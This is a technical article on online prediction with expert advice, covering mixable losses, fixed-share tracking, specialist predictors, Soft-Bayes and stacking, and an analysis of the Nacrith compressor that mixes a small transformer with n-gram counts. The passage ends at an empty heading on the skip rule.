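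Each forecast p corresponds to the point with coordinates exp(−η × loss if the outcome is 0) and exp(−η × loss if it is 1), so better forecasts lie further from the origin. The pseudo-prediction is an average of the components' points. Under log loss with η = 1, the forecasts form a straight line, and any average of points on the line is also on it. Under square loss with η up to 2, the curve bulges away from the origin, so some permitted forecast always lies at or beyond the average. Under absolute loss, the two coordinates multiply to a constant, so the curve is a hyperbola that bends towards the origin, and no permitted forecast matches the average of differing points. Vovk and Zhdanov report that a learner can guarantee a regret of at most (ln N)/η exactly when the region made up of the curve and everything worse than it is convex.

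Every learner has this trouble under absolute loss, as an example with coin flips shows. Suppose the outcomes are fair coin flips, and one component always predicts 0 while the other always predicts 1. Every forecast has an expected absolute loss of 1/2, so any learner expects to lose T/2 in T steps. The better component does better by luck, because the numbers of zeros and ones are rarely equal. The expected gap is about 0.4 · √T, or 40 after 10,000 flips, and every learner has at least this much expected regret. Under square loss, a learner can avoid this regret by always forecasting 1/2. It loses 2,500 in 10,000 flips, while the better component loses about 4,960. With mixable losses, hedging when the components disagree reduces the learner's loss enough to make up for its uncertainty about which one to follow.

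Regret of order √T is also achievable for absolute loss. Kalnishkan and Vyugin (2007), in *The Weak Aggregating Algorithm and Weak Mixability*, average the components' losses directly, without the exponentials, and decrease the learning rate in proportion to 1/√t. If no single loss exceeds L, the regret is at most 2L√(T ln N), which is 167 in the coin example. Vovk's algorithm with η = 1 instead guarantees a total absolute loss of at most about 1.32 times the best component's loss plus 1.32 ln N, according to Chernov, Kalnishkan and colleagues (2010) in *Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice*. This guarantee is better when some component is nearly perfect.

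If the learner must predict 0 or 1 deterministically and the loss counts mistakes, even regret of order √T is impossible. An adversary can make every prediction wrong, while one of the two constant components (always 0 or always 1) is right at least half the time. Kalnishkan and Vyugin point out that choosing the prediction at random brings the expected regret back to order √T.

### Whether the constant can be improved

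For mixable losses, (ln N)/η with the largest usable η is the best constant any learner can guarantee. Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth and, separately, Vovk published proofs of this in 1998 for a large number of components N, and Chris Watkins extended the result to every N. Vovk's 1998 theorem also covers losses that aren't mixable. Suppose some method guarantees a total loss of at most C times the best component's plus A · ln N, for every N and every sequence. Then, under mild conditions, the aggregating algorithm with equal prior weights and a suitable η achieves the same or smaller C and A.

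In these theorems, an adversary chooses the components' predictions as well as the outcomes. Chernov and colleagues caution that the optimality results apply to components that may predict anything at any step. For a fixed pool, the achievable limit can be lower, as it was for the three components that always gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

### When the whole family of models is wrong

Statisticians often use a family of models with d adjustable numbers θ, rather than N separate models, and pick the θ that fits best. In *On Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning*, Marsden, Duchi and Valiant (2021) ask what happens if the data don't come from any member of the family. They measure the misspecification by γ, the total variation distance from the true distribution to the nearest member. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities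 that the two distributions assign to the same event.

Marsden and colleagues' main example is logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome by giving "yes" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ·x)) for input x. A learner confined to the family must choose a single θ before each prediction. They prove that, for some distributions within distance γ of the family, any such learner's regret relative to the best member is at least of order √(γn) after n examples. The aggregating algorithm averages all the members' predictions, and its regret is at most of order d log n on any data. Going from ten thousand examples to a million multiplies √(γn) by 10 and d log n by 1.5.

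The √(γn) bound doesn't hold forever, but it can hold for a very long time. How long depends on the largest value that θ·x can take, which is the logarithm of the most extreme odds the family allows. If that value is 20, the bound holds for at least 59,000 examples by the formula of Marsden and colleagues; if it is 40, for at least 340 billion. Some families have no such exponentially long slow period. One is linear regression with normally distributed errors, where log loss amounts to square loss on the prediction.

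Averaging probabilities avoids the lower bound because log loss curves differently in probabilities than in θ. Suppose two logistic models have θ = 2 and θ = 20, the input is x = 1, and the outcome is "no". Their losses are 2.1 and 20 nats. The model halfway between them, θ = 11, has a loss of 11 nats, about the average of the two. The loss is almost linear in θ in this region, so averaging θ brings no gain, much as under absolute loss. Averaging the two models' probabilities instead gives a loss of 2.8 nats, only ln 2 above that of the better model.

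A learner confined to the family can't reproduce this average, because the average isn't a logistic curve. It matches the model θ = 2.8 at x = 1 and the model θ = 9.2 at x = 0.1, but the learner has to use one θ for all inputs.

The order d log n comes from adding up prior weights, as with near-copies in a finite pool. The settings of θ whose total loss is within a constant of the best setting's occupy a share of the space that shrinks like a power of n, with an exponent proportional to d, so the logarithm of one over that share is of order d log n. Marsden and colleagues show that this is close to optimal for models like logistic regression, since no learner of any kind can improve on it by more than a constant times log n, even if the data come from a member of the family.

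The aggregating algorithm's guarantee is still relative to the best single member of the family. Marsden and colleagues describe a case in which the best member has no predictive power, although an average of two members predicts perfectly. The guarantee does not extend to that average. They also prove that, under regularity conditions including a unique best θ, the algorithm's predictions converge to those of the single member that fits the data best. If a person's behaviour lies outside the family, the algorithm won't come to match it by blending members.

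Averaging over every θ takes a lot of computation, so for their experiments Marsden and colleagues fitted separate models to random subsets, each containing two thirds of the data, and averaged those. This turns the family back into a finite pool of trained models. They weighted each model by its loss on the full data set, including the part it had trained on, so the ln N bound on new data does not directly apply.

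### Components that react to the learner's forecast

So far, the components have announced their predictions before the learner makes its forecast. Vovk (2007), in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, considers components that respond to the learner's forecast. People tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, so a useful component might move the learner's forecast towards 1/2. This is circular, because the learner needs the components' predictions to make its forecast, and this component needs the forecast to make its prediction.

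Under log loss, the learner can often solve for its forecast directly. Suppose one component always gives rain a probability of 0.9, and another predicts the midpoint between the learner's forecast p and 1/2. With equal weights, p must equal the average of 0.9 and p/2 + 1/4, so p = 0.767. The second component then predicts 0.633, and the average of 0.633 and 0.9 is 0.767.

Vovk's general method, defensive forecasting, keeps track of the quantity

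Q = Σ wᵢ · exp( η × (learner's total loss − component i's total loss) )

Q starts at 1. If the learner can always choose a forecast that keeps Q from rising, every term stays at or below 1, so the regret relative to component i is at most (1/η) ln(1/wᵢ), as before. For square loss, log loss and other mixable losses in a suitable form, Vovk shows that Q does not rise on average when the outcome is drawn with the learner's probability p.

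With two outcomes, this is enough to find a forecast that works for both. If p = 0 doesn't work, Q would rise there on a 1 but not on a 0. If p = 1 doesn't work either, Q would rise there on a 0 but not on a 1. The two possible changes in Q must therefore be equal at some p between 0 and 1. At that point both equal their average, which isn't positive, so Q doesn't rise on either outcome. The argument requires the components to react continuously. A component that jumps from 1 to 0 as soon as the forecast reaches 1/2 could leave the learner without a forecast that works. In 2007 Vovk doubted whether the aggregating algorithm could handle reactive components, but Chernov and colleagues later adapted it with a fixed-point calculation and obtained the same bound.

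Defensive forecasting can also serve users who judge the same forecasts by different losses. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) explains that a weighted sum of finitely many quantities like Q has the same property, so the learner can include a term for each pair of component and loss. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, 2026) gives regret bounds for proper losses, which a forecaster minimizes in expectation by reporting its true probability. One forecaster can have constant regret under both log loss and square loss at once. For all mixable proper losses together, the best achievable regret grows as T^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors. For all bounded proper losses together, regret proportional to T is unavoidable even with two components, because an adversary can wait for the data and then choose a loss with a jump placed to make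 the forecaster's regret large.

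## Data on which the best predictor keeps changing

A guarantee relative to the best single component is weak when no component predicts well throughout the data. For example, a text of a million tokens might consist of 100 equal segments that alternate between program code and dialogue. Component A loses 1 nat per token on code and 3 on dialogue, and component B does the reverse.

| Method | Total loss in nats |
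|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 2.00 million |
| Bayes mixture of A and B | 2.00 million |
| Constant half-and-half blend | 1.57 million |
| A on all the code, B on all the dialogue | 1.00 million |

The Bayes mixture does badly because its weights depend on the whole past. After the first 10,000 tokens of code, A is 20,000 nats ahead and B's weight is about e⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, which a program that stores weights as ordinary floating-point numbers would round to zero. When the dialogue begins, B gains 2 nats per token, so it catches up only at the end of the segment, just as the code returns. The mixture therefore predicts almost exactly as A does throughout, even on the dialogue. Its regret relative to the best component is zero, so the ln N bound holds but does not rule out this poor performance.

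The half-and-half blend does better, even though its weights never change. On each token, one component assigns a probability of e⁻¹, or 0.37, and the other assigns e⁻³, or 0.05. The average is 0.21, so the blend's loss is 1.57 nats per token.

### Fixed share

To come close to the 1.00 million, a learner has to keep some weight on components that have recently done badly. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, adapted Vovk's aggregating algorithm to do this. Under log loss, their fixed-share method adds one operation to the Bayes mixture:

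1. Predict with the weighted average of the components' probabilities.
2. After the outcome, update every weight by Bayes' rule.
3. Take a small fraction α of each component's new weight and divide it equally among the other components.

If vᵢ* is component i's weight after step 2, its weight for the next prediction is

vᵢ = (1 − α) · vᵢ* + α · (1 − vᵢ*)/(N − 1)

Suppose α is 1/10,000. During a long stretch of code, B's weight settles slightly above 0.0001. When dialogue starts, each token multiplies the odds of B against A by e², or about 7.4. After five tokens B has about 74% of the weight, whereas the Bayes mixture would have needed 10,000 tokens to give B 50%.

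Vovk (1999), in *Derandomizing Stochastic Prediction Strategies*, showed that fixed share is itself a Bayes mixture, only over a much larger pool. Each member of this pool is a complete schedule that specifies which component to use at every step. To assign prior weights, imagine drawing a schedule at random: pick the first component uniformly, and after each step move to a different component with probability α. A particular schedule with k switches in T steps then has prior weight

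(1/N) · (α/(N − 1))ᵏ · (1 − α)^(T − k − 1)

By dominance, the regret relative to that schedule is at most minus the logarithm of its prior weight:

ln N + k ln((N − 1)/α) + (T − k − 1) ln(1/(1 − α))

For the alternating text, with 99 switches and α at 1/10,000, the three terms are 0.7, 911.8 and 100.0 nats. The total is about 1,010 nats, or a thousandth of a nat per token, so fixed share loses at most about 1.001 million nats. Listing the positions of the 99 switches in a header would take almost as much, 1,009 nats. With a thousand components instead of two, the bound is about 1,700 nats, because each switch could be to any of 999 other components.

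The pool of schedules is enormous (2 to the power of a million for two components), but the method doesn't have to store it. All the schedules that currently use component i make the same next prediction, so the method needs only their combined weight, which steps 2 and 3 compute. It therefore keeps one weight per component, and the time per step is proportional to N. Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev (2018), in *Aggregating Strategies for Long-term Forecasting*, describe this method as inference about a hidden sequence of active components. No such sequence needs to exist for the bound to hold, because, as with the ordinary mixture, it holds on any data.

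### Choosing the switching rate

The learner has to choose α without knowing how often the best component will change. In the example, an α ten times too large raises the bound from 1,010 to about 1,690 nats, and one ten times too small raises it to about 1,150. Both increases are small compared with the million nats saved. A constant α is more of a problem over a very long run, because it adds about α nats to the loss at each step even if the best component never changes. Korotin and colleagues list the regret of fixed share as growing in proportion to T with a constant α and like ln T with a decreasing α. For example, if α is 1/t at step t, staying with one component for a million steps adds 13.8 nats in total, and the bound for the alternating text is about 1,285.

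One can also average over α. Vovk gives a prior over switching rates for which the bound on the alternating text is about 1,019 nats, 6 more than with a well-chosen α. Computing this average exactly takes time proportional to t at step t, but one can use a few values of α instead of the continuous range. Running fixed share with five different rates and putting a Bayes mixture on top adds at most ln 5, or 1.6 nats, to the loss of the best of the five, and each component still runs only once per token. Bousquet, in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms*, also tunes α automatically. He finds that the additional loss equals the loss from having to estimate a coin's bias from its flips. His method needs memory proportional to N times T.

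When the loss at each step is at most 1, Herbster and Warmuth can bound the additional loss by an amount that depends on the number of switches and the loss of the best schedule, but not on the length of the data. In this variant, a component gives up more weight the more it loses, and none after a perfect prediction. Log loss has no upper limit, so the result doesn't carry over to it directly.

Tracking also stops being worthwhile when the data alternate too fast. With two components and α = 1/2, step 3 resets both weights to one half every time, so fixed share becomes the half-and-half blend. If the segments averaged four tokens, the best α would be about 1/4, and the bound would allow 0.56 nats per token more than perfect switching, barely less than the blend's 0.57.

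### When a slow learner overtakes a fast one

In the alternating text, the best component changes because the subject does. It can also change on uniform data if the components are still learning. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) demonstrates this with Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One component predicts each character from the character before it, the other from the two characters before it, and both estimate their probabilities as they go. The two-character model has many more probabilities to learn, so it predicts worse for roughly the first 100,000 characters and falls about 40,000 bits behind. After that it predicts better, but it doesn't make up those 40,000 bits until about character 310,000.

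For those 210,000 characters the Bayes mixture keeps predicting like the one-character model, and so misses a saving of about 40,000 bits. Fixed share with α set to one over the length of the text would add about 21 bits of loss for the single switch. Van Erven and colleagues concede that both models are crude, but argue that it is common for a simple model to be better on little data and a richer one on more.

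Their own remedy, the switch distribution, is also a Bayes mixture over schedules, and they note that it is closely related to fixed share. The switch distribution's running time is proportional to the number of components times the number of steps. Vovk treats a similar case in which a learner fits polynomials and can change the degree only by raising it by one. Each switch then has only one possible destination, so the ln(N − 1) term for each switch disappears.

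Van Erven and colleagues use the catch-up effect to explain an old dilemma in statistics. Of the two standard criteria for choosing among models, AIC tends to give better predictions, while BIC is consistent, meaning that with enough data it selects the smallest model that contains the truth. Bayesian methods, like BIC, are consistent but can converge more slowly than AIC, by a factor of up to order log n. Van Erven and colleagues prove that under broad conditions the switch distribution is consistent and also converges at the optimal rate, and say this resolves the dilemma. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) says only that the dilemma is "almost" solved, to within a factor of order log log n. A complete solution is impossible in general because every consistent method must predict slightly worse than the optimum in some situations, as Yuhong Yang proved in 2005.

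### Components that abstain

Fixed share detects a change in the text only through its losses, but often the change is visible beforehand, for instance when a marker opens each block of code. In *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, Freund, Schapire and colleagues let each component abstain outside its speciality. The learner predicts with the weighted average of the active components. After the outcome, it updates their weights by Bayes' rule, scaled to keep their combined weight the same, and leaves the abstaining components' weights unchanged. *Soft-Bayes*, the 2019 paper on competing with blends, explains why this works: abstaining is equivalent to predicting exactly what the mixture predicts, so it neither raises nor lowers a component's weight.

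Because any single specialist may abstain most of the time, the learner is better compared with a set of k specialists that covers the data, with exactly one active at every step. With N specialists in the pool and equal prior weights, the theorem of Freund and colleagues implies that the learner's total log loss exceeds the set's by at most k ln(N/k). If the pool has 500 models that predict only code and 500 that predict only dialogue, the regret relative to the best pair is at most 2 ln 500, or 12.4 nats, however many times the text alternates between the two, compared with fixed share's bound of about 1,700 nats for a thousand components.

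The reduction in loss depends on recognising the situation before the token arrives. If the rule for abstaining responded five tokens late to each of the 99 changes, the wrong specialist would be active for 495 tokens at 2 extra nats each, or 990 nats in total. That is about as much as fixed share loses in discovering the changes with two components and no such rule.

Letting predictors abstain can also make a huge pool manageable. Suppose a fixed table predicts each bit from the ten before it. There are 1,024 possible contexts and so 2¹⁰²⁴ tables, far too many to run. Freund and colleagues instead use 2,048 specialists, one for each combination of a context and a predicted bit. Only two are active at any step, and under absolute loss the bound is the same as for the full set of tables. The method also suits text classification, because a specialist tied to a word can abstain on every article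 that doesn't contain it. William Cohen and Yoram Singer had already used one of these algorithms that way with good results.

Freund and colleagues also apply the idea to changing data, with one specialist for each combination of component, start time and end time. There are infinitely many specialists, but the calculation reduces to N weights. The method can be run without knowing T or the number of switches in advance. Its bound is looser than fixed share's by about ln T per segment, or about 1,400 nats for the alternating text.

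### Competing with the best fixed blend

If the data switch between code and dialogue too often to track, and there is no sign of which comes next, the natural standard is the best constant blend of the predictors. In the example that blend is half and half, but in general the right proportions are unknown. One can treat every possible blend as a component and take a Bayes mixture of them all. Thomas Cover introduced this construction in 1991 as an investment method called the universal portfolio. If an investor always keeps the same fractions of her wealth in each stock, her wealth changes each day by a factor equal to the weighted average of the stocks' returns. Similarly, a blend's probability for a text is the product, over the tokens, of weighted averages of the predictors' probabilities. Vovk notes that the universal portfolio is a case of the aggregating algorithm with uncountably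 many components.

With a suitable prior over blends, the regret relative to the best blend is of order ((N − 1)/2) · ln T. This is because regret typically grows like (d/2) · ln T for a family of models with d adjustable numbers, and a blend of N components has d = N − 1 free weights. The regret is about 7 nats for A and B over a million tokens, and about 6,900 nats for a thousand components over the same number of tokens.

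Averaging over all blends takes a lot of computation when there are many components. For two components, a fine grid of proportions is enough, but a thousand require an integral in 999 dimensions. *Soft-Bayes* reports that nobody had an implementation running in time proportional to N and that one seems unlikely to exist. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala found a sampling method whose running time is polynomial in N but far from linear. Another algorithm, the online Newton step, also has regret logarithmic in T and takes time proportional to N² per step. For a thousand language models, N² is a million, which is small compared with the roughly two trillion operations per token needed to run the models. Speed matters more when there are many components and each takes little computation to run.

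*Soft-Bayes* accepts a larger regret in return for time proportional to N. The algorithm of the same name predicts with the weighted average M and then updates each weight by

new wᵢ = wᵢ · (1 − η + η · pᵢ/M)

where pᵢ is the probability that component i gave to the outcome. With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule. With a small η, each weight moves only a fraction η of the way towards its Bayes update, so the weights don't rush to one promising component. A component that gave the outcome probability zero keeps 1 − η of its weight, where Bayes' rule would have eliminated it.

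With the best setting of η, the regret relative to any constant blend is at most

2√(T N ln N) + ln N

This is about 2,355 nats for A and B over a million tokens. For a thousand components it is about 166,000 nats, or 0.17 per token, which is a weak guarantee. But if only five of the thousand are ever the best predictor of a token, and η is set accordingly, the limit falls to about 11,800 nats.

Actual losses can be far below the bound. On the alternating text, setting η from the bound gives about 0.0006, which is still large enough for the weights to follow the segments, swinging between roughly 1% and 99%. The total loss would be about 1.4 million nats, less than that of the best constant blend.

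Older methods that also run in about linear time can fail badly here. The exponentiated gradient algorithm multiplies each weight by exp(η · pᵢ/M) and rescales. If a component with a tiny weight predicts well, pᵢ/M is very large and the component takes nearly all the weight in one step. *Soft-Bayes* gives an example with two components that are always certain of different outcomes. One is wrong for the first half of the data, and after that they alternate in being wrong. For any constant η, some sequence of this kind makes the exponentiated gradient algorithm's regret grow almost in proportion to T. Under Soft-Bayes, no weight can rise by more than η in a step.

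Basic Soft-Bayes needs to know T to set η. Another version avoids this by decreasing η over time and redistributing a little of the weight according to the prior at each step. This redistribution is a form of fixed share, and it also lets the algorithm recover when a different component becomes the best.

### Bayes weights and stacking

Bayes weights end up on one component even when every component is wrong. With equal priors, the ratio of two components' weights is the exponential of the difference in their total losses, and that difference normally keeps growing. If one model's loss is lower by 0.001 nats per token, it is 10 nats ahead after 10,000 tokens, and its weight is about 22,000 times the other's. This is right if one of the two is the true source, but if neither is, the weight still goes to the better one, even though the best predictor available may be a blend.

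This also happens without segments, for example when code and dialogue tokens come in random order and 60% of them are code. A then loses 1.8 nats per token on average and B loses 2.2, so after a thousand tokens A is typically 400 nats ahead and has practically all the Bayes weight. But a constant blend with 63% of the weight on A loses only 1.55 nats per token on average. If code made up more than 88% of the tokens, A alone would do better than any blend of the two.

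Stacking is a way of finding such proportions. It chooses the weights that give the blend as a whole the lowest log loss on data that the components weren't fitted to. When data are scarce, one can leave out a single observation, fit every component to the rest, record the probabilities they give to the missing one, and repeat for all the observations. Then one looks for the constant weights that maximise

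Σ over observations of ln( Σ wₖ · component k's probability for the omitted observation )

Because the weighted sum is inside the logarithm, a component that predicts well where the others predict badly reduces the mixture's loss on those observations, even if its own total loss is high.

Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried this on statistical models written by a language model, in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* ("M-open" is the statisticians' term for misspecification). In Large Language Bayes, Justin Domke's method, a user describes a problem in words, a language model writes many small statistical programs for it, and a Bayes mixture combines the fitted programs. There is little reason to expect the true process to be among these programs.

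The three tasks were to predict the expected annual losses of American counties from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires, with 20 counties for fitting and 10 for testing. For each task, Qwen2.5 Coder 32B wrote 250 programs from a description, and Bhide and colleagues discarded duplicates and programs that didn't run. Exact leave-one-out probabilities were too hard to compute for these programs, so they used a lower bound. They also added a penalty for moving away from the Bayes weights.

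| Task | Largest Bayes weight | Largest stacking weights | Test log loss, Bayes | Test log loss, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238 | 5.983 | 5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | 370.340 | 370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | 177.922 | 177.897 |

The Bayes weights did collapse onto one program in every task, after only 20 observations. Stacking spread the weight across programs, and for hurricanes it gave almost none to the program Bayes' rule had chosen. But its predictions were not detectably better on the test counties, of which there were only ten. Bhide and colleagues claim only comparable accuracy, with weights that better represent the uncertainty about which program to use, and say the result depends on how good and how varied the programs are. The flood programs seem to have lacked variety. Moving 41% of the weight to a second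 program left the test loss unchanged to three decimal places, as one would expect if the two programs made nearly identical predictions.

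## A compressor that mixes a language model with n-gram counts

All these bounds limit a mixture's total log loss, which data compression measures directly as compressed file size. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks more than 200 programs by how small they make enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. It also lists their results on enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of the same copy.

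The ranking adds the size of the decompression program to the size of the compressed file, so a program can't rank first by storing Wikipedia inside itself. The bound for Solomonoff's mixture similarly adds a program's length in bits to the program's loss.

### PAQ, cmix and logistic mixing

Many of the programs near the top combine a large number of small models. Matt Mahoney started one family of these programs, PAQ, whose members predict a file one bit at a time. In *Adaptive Weighing of Context Models for Lossless Data Compression*, Mahoney (2005) lets each model base its predictions on any function of the earlier data. One model might count what followed the last three letters, and another what followed the last whole word. Byron Knoll's cmix takes most of its models from PAQ programs and their relatives. According to Knoll's page *CMIX*, version 20 has 2,090 models and needs at least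 32 gigabytes of memory.

Early versions of PAQ averaged the models' probabilities. *The PAQ Data Compression Programs* dates the change to a neural network to PAQ7. In its simplest form, the network converts each model's probability pᵢ for a 1 into log-odds, adds these up with weights, and converts the sum back:

P = squash( Σ wᵢ · stretch(pᵢ) ), where stretch(p) = ln( p/(1 − p) ) and squash(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

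This is logistic mixing. The table compares it with averaging for two models.

| The models' probabilities for a 1 | Average, weights ½ and ½ | Logistic, weights ½ and ½ | Logistic, weights 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.99 | 0.745 | 0.909 | 0.990 |
| 0.90 and 0.99 | 0.945 | 0.968 | 0.999 |

A model that gives 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so it adds nothing to the sum, whereas in an average it pulls the result towards 0.5. In a comment on the blog post *context weighting vs escaping* (2010), Mahoney points out that logistic mixing favours confident predictions. The weights don't have to sum to one and can be negative, as *Visualizing Probability Update Schemes Part 2* (2018) explains, so the result can lie outside the range of the models' predictions. In the bottom right cell of the table, two models that agree produce a probability higher than either gave. The higher probability is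 correct if the models have independent evidence, but too high if both counted the same thing.

Logistic mixing has no ln N bound of the kind proved for averages, because dominance fails. Suppose both models give a 1 probability 0.1, both weights are 1, and a 1 occurs. The mixture gives it probability 0.012 and loses 4.4 nats, while each model alone loses 2.3. The weights therefore have to be learned. After each bit, the program adds a small multiple of (bit − P) · stretch(pᵢ) to each wᵢ, which moves the weights in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Regret bounds exist for mixers that learn this way, but they need separate proofs.

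cmix also keeps many sets of weights and chooses among them according to the recent input. A model can therefore have a large weight inside a table and a small one in ordinary prose.

Version 21 of cmix compresses enwik8 to 1.17 bits per byte, and paq8px, a recent PAQ program, compresses it to 1.27. Context tree weighting, which Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995, reaches 1.89 in the implementation that Mahoney lists. It is a true Bayes mixture over a very large pool of models that predict from the last few symbols, and it has a proved bound. Much of the gap presumably comes from the pool rather than the mixing rule, since none of its models resembles cmix's more elaborate ones. The bound holds only relative to the models in the pool, which predict English rather poorly.

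Bellard (2019) observed in *Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks* that the best compressors at the time still used neural networks mostly to mix the statistics of hand-coded models. His program, nncp, trains a transformer from scratch on the file while compressing it. Nncp now leads Mahoney's ranking, about 1% ahead of cmix.

### How Nacrith works

*Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) describes a compressor with just two components, one of them trained in advance. The first is SmolLM2-135M, a transformer with 135 million parameters and a context of up to 2,048 tokens. The second is an n-gram model, which counts which tokens have followed each run of one to four tokens in the current document. It starts with no information about the language but quickly learns a document's names and stock phrases. Both components predict over the same vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so their probabilities are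 easy to average.

The n-gram model starts with a table of how often each token has occurred, with one added to every count so that no token has probability zero. It then mixes in counts from successively longer contexts, starting with one token. If a context has occurred n times, its counts get weight n/(n + 5) and the prediction from the previous step gets the rest.

For each token, the compressor does the following:

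1. Compute the n-gram model's probabilities. If their entropy (the model's expected loss if its own probabilities were correct) is below 1.5 bits, encode the token with them and don't run the transformer at all.
2. Otherwise, run the transformer and adjust its probabilities with a small correction for each token in the vocabulary. The program learns these corrections from the document as it goes.
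3. Average the two components' probabilities, with weights that start at 0.85 for the transformer and 0.15 for the n-gram model. For the first 100 tokens, use the transformer alone.
4. After encoding the token, multiply each component's weight by the probability it gave the token, raised to the power η, and rescale the weights to sum to one.

Step 4 is Bayes' rule if η = 1. The correction in step 2 doesn't affect the theory, because a component is allowed to keep learning from the past.

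Tacconelli also considered geometric mixing, which multiplies the components' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales. Mattern (2013), in *Mixing Strategies in Data Compression*, had shown that geometric mixing explains PAQ's logistic mixing and extends it from bits to larger alphabets. Tacconelli rejected it because an n-gram model with nearly uniform probabilities flattens the result, but the flattening depends on the weights summing to one. Suppose the transformer gives one token probability 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over 1,000 others, while the n-gram model is uniform. Weights of 0.85 and 0.15 reduce the 0.9 to 0.70, below the 0.765 that averaging gives. With weights of 1 and 0.15, which PAQ allows, it stays at 0.9.

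### The results

Nacrith compresses enwik8 to 0.939 bits per byte and cmix compresses it to 1.17, but the figures aren't comparable because Nacrith's omits about 500 megabytes of transformer weights, five times the size of enwik8. Mahoney's rules count those weights, so under them Nacrith would do worse than leaving the file uncompressed. Tacconelli also says that Wikipedia is almost certainly in the transformer's training data, so part of the result may be memorisation.

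He therefore ran a second test on a British government report about measuring deprivation, published in October 2025, a year after the release of SmolLM2. Nacrith used 0.723 bits per byte. FineZip, another compressor, used 0.977 with the same transformer, and cmix used 1.148. This is a better test, but one 334-kilobyte document is a small sample, and some of its wording may come from earlier published editions of the report.

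The comparison with FineZip doesn't isolate the effect of mixing, because the two programs also encode probabilities with different precision. To find out what each part of Nacrith contributes, Tacconelli added the parts one at a time and measured the compressed size of two files, the first megabyte of enwik8 and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.

| Version | enwik8, first megabyte (bits per byte) | *Alice* (bits per byte) |
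|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 16-bit probabilities | 1.817 | 1.861 |
| With 24-bit probabilities | 1.300 | 1.358 |
| With the learned corrections | 1.285 | 1.341 |
| With the n-gram model and the skip rule | 0.897 | 0.940 |
| Full system | 0.896 | 0.939 |

The largest gain comes from raising the arithmetic coder's precision from 16 to 24 bits, not from mixing. The coder divides a whole number of units among the tokens, and every token must get at least one. At 16 bits there are 65,536 units, and this minimum uses 49,152 of them. That is like putting a floor under the probabilities with ε = 0.75, which adds about 2 bits per token to the compressed length. At 24 bits, the minimum uses 0.3% of the units and adds almost nothing.

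The next largest gain, 0.388 bits per byte on enwik8 and 0.401 on *Alice*, came with the n-gram model and the skip rule in step 1. Tacconelli attributes the gain to the skip rule, because the averaging in step 3 had almost no effect. Within a few dozen tokens, the transformer had almost all the weight, and the n-gram model's weight eventually fell below 10⁻³⁰⁰. From then on, the mixer output the transformer's predictions unchanged.

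### Why the mixer contributed so little

Tacconelli added the n-gram model and the skip rule together, so the table alone doesn't show which was responsible. But theory supports his explanation. Under Bayes' rule, a mixture never has a lower total loss than its best component. If the transformer was the better component overall on the tokens where both made predictions, averaging couldn't have reduced the loss below the transformer's, let alone by 30%.

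The guarantee held. With η = 1 and a prior weight of 0.85, the mixture's total loss over an entire file is at most ln(1/0.85), or 0.16 nats (less than a quarter of a bit), above the transformer's. Adding the n-gram model could therefore add almost nothing to the loss, but it was also almost useless, because the mixture was being compared with a transformer that the compressor already had.

The n-gram model was useful only on particular tokens. Bayes weights can't reflect this because they depend on the whole past. cmix avoids this problem by choosing its weights according to the recent input, and the specialists of Freund and colleagues do so by abstaining from some predictions.

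The paper doesn't give the value of η, and its pseudocode omits the averaging step described in the text. The value is presumably set in the program, which Tacconelli has archived as *Source code of Nacrith* (2026). Judging by the reported speed, η may be less than 1. If the transformer is ahead by 5 nats per token and η = 1, its weight passes 0.99 after one token, not the few dozen reported. With η = 0.1, it takes six tokens. But Tacconelli calls the update equivalent to Bayesian updating, which is exact only for η = 1, and "a few dozen" may be a loose description.

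The theory depends on this value of η. A smaller η only raises the limit on how far the mixture can fall behind. With η = 0.1, the limit relative to the transformer is 1.6 nats, which is still negligible. For η above 1, there is no constant limit. An example is the two components that always give "1" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, on data that alternate 1, 0, 1, 0. With equal prior weights and η = 2, the mixture gives too high a probability to another 1 after every 1, and a 0 follows. After a hundred steps it is about 25 nats behind either component and the gap keeps growing, whereas with η = 1 it is not behind either component after the same hundred steps.

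During the 100-token warm-up, the compressor uses exactly the transformer's predictions, so its loss equals the transformer's. The bound relative to the n-gram model doesn't cover the warm-up, but this hardly matters, because the n-gram model has almost no counts by then and loses about 11 nats on each new word.

### Weights that round to zero

A weight of 10⁻³⁰⁰ is close to the limit of what a computer can store. The usual 64-bit format rounds positive numbers smaller than about 10⁻³²⁴ to zero. At η = 1, an n-gram model that starts with a weight of 0.15 falls to 10⁻³⁰⁰ once it is 689 nats behind. If it falls behind by 5 nats per token, that takes about 138 tokens.

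In exact arithmetic, a tiny weight can recover if its component later predicts better for long enough, but a weight that the program rounds to zero stays zero. If this happens to the n-gram model's weight, the bound relative to that model no longer holds.

Storing the logarithms of the weights prevents this, provided the program never recomputes them from the rounded weights. Nacrith's update rule uses logarithms, but Tacconelli says that the weights reached "floating-point zero", which suggests that rounding occurred. Fixed share would also keep the n-gram model's weight from vanishing. But neither remedy would have produced the gain from the skip rule if the tokens that the n-gram model predicts well are isolated from one another in the text.

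### The skip rule

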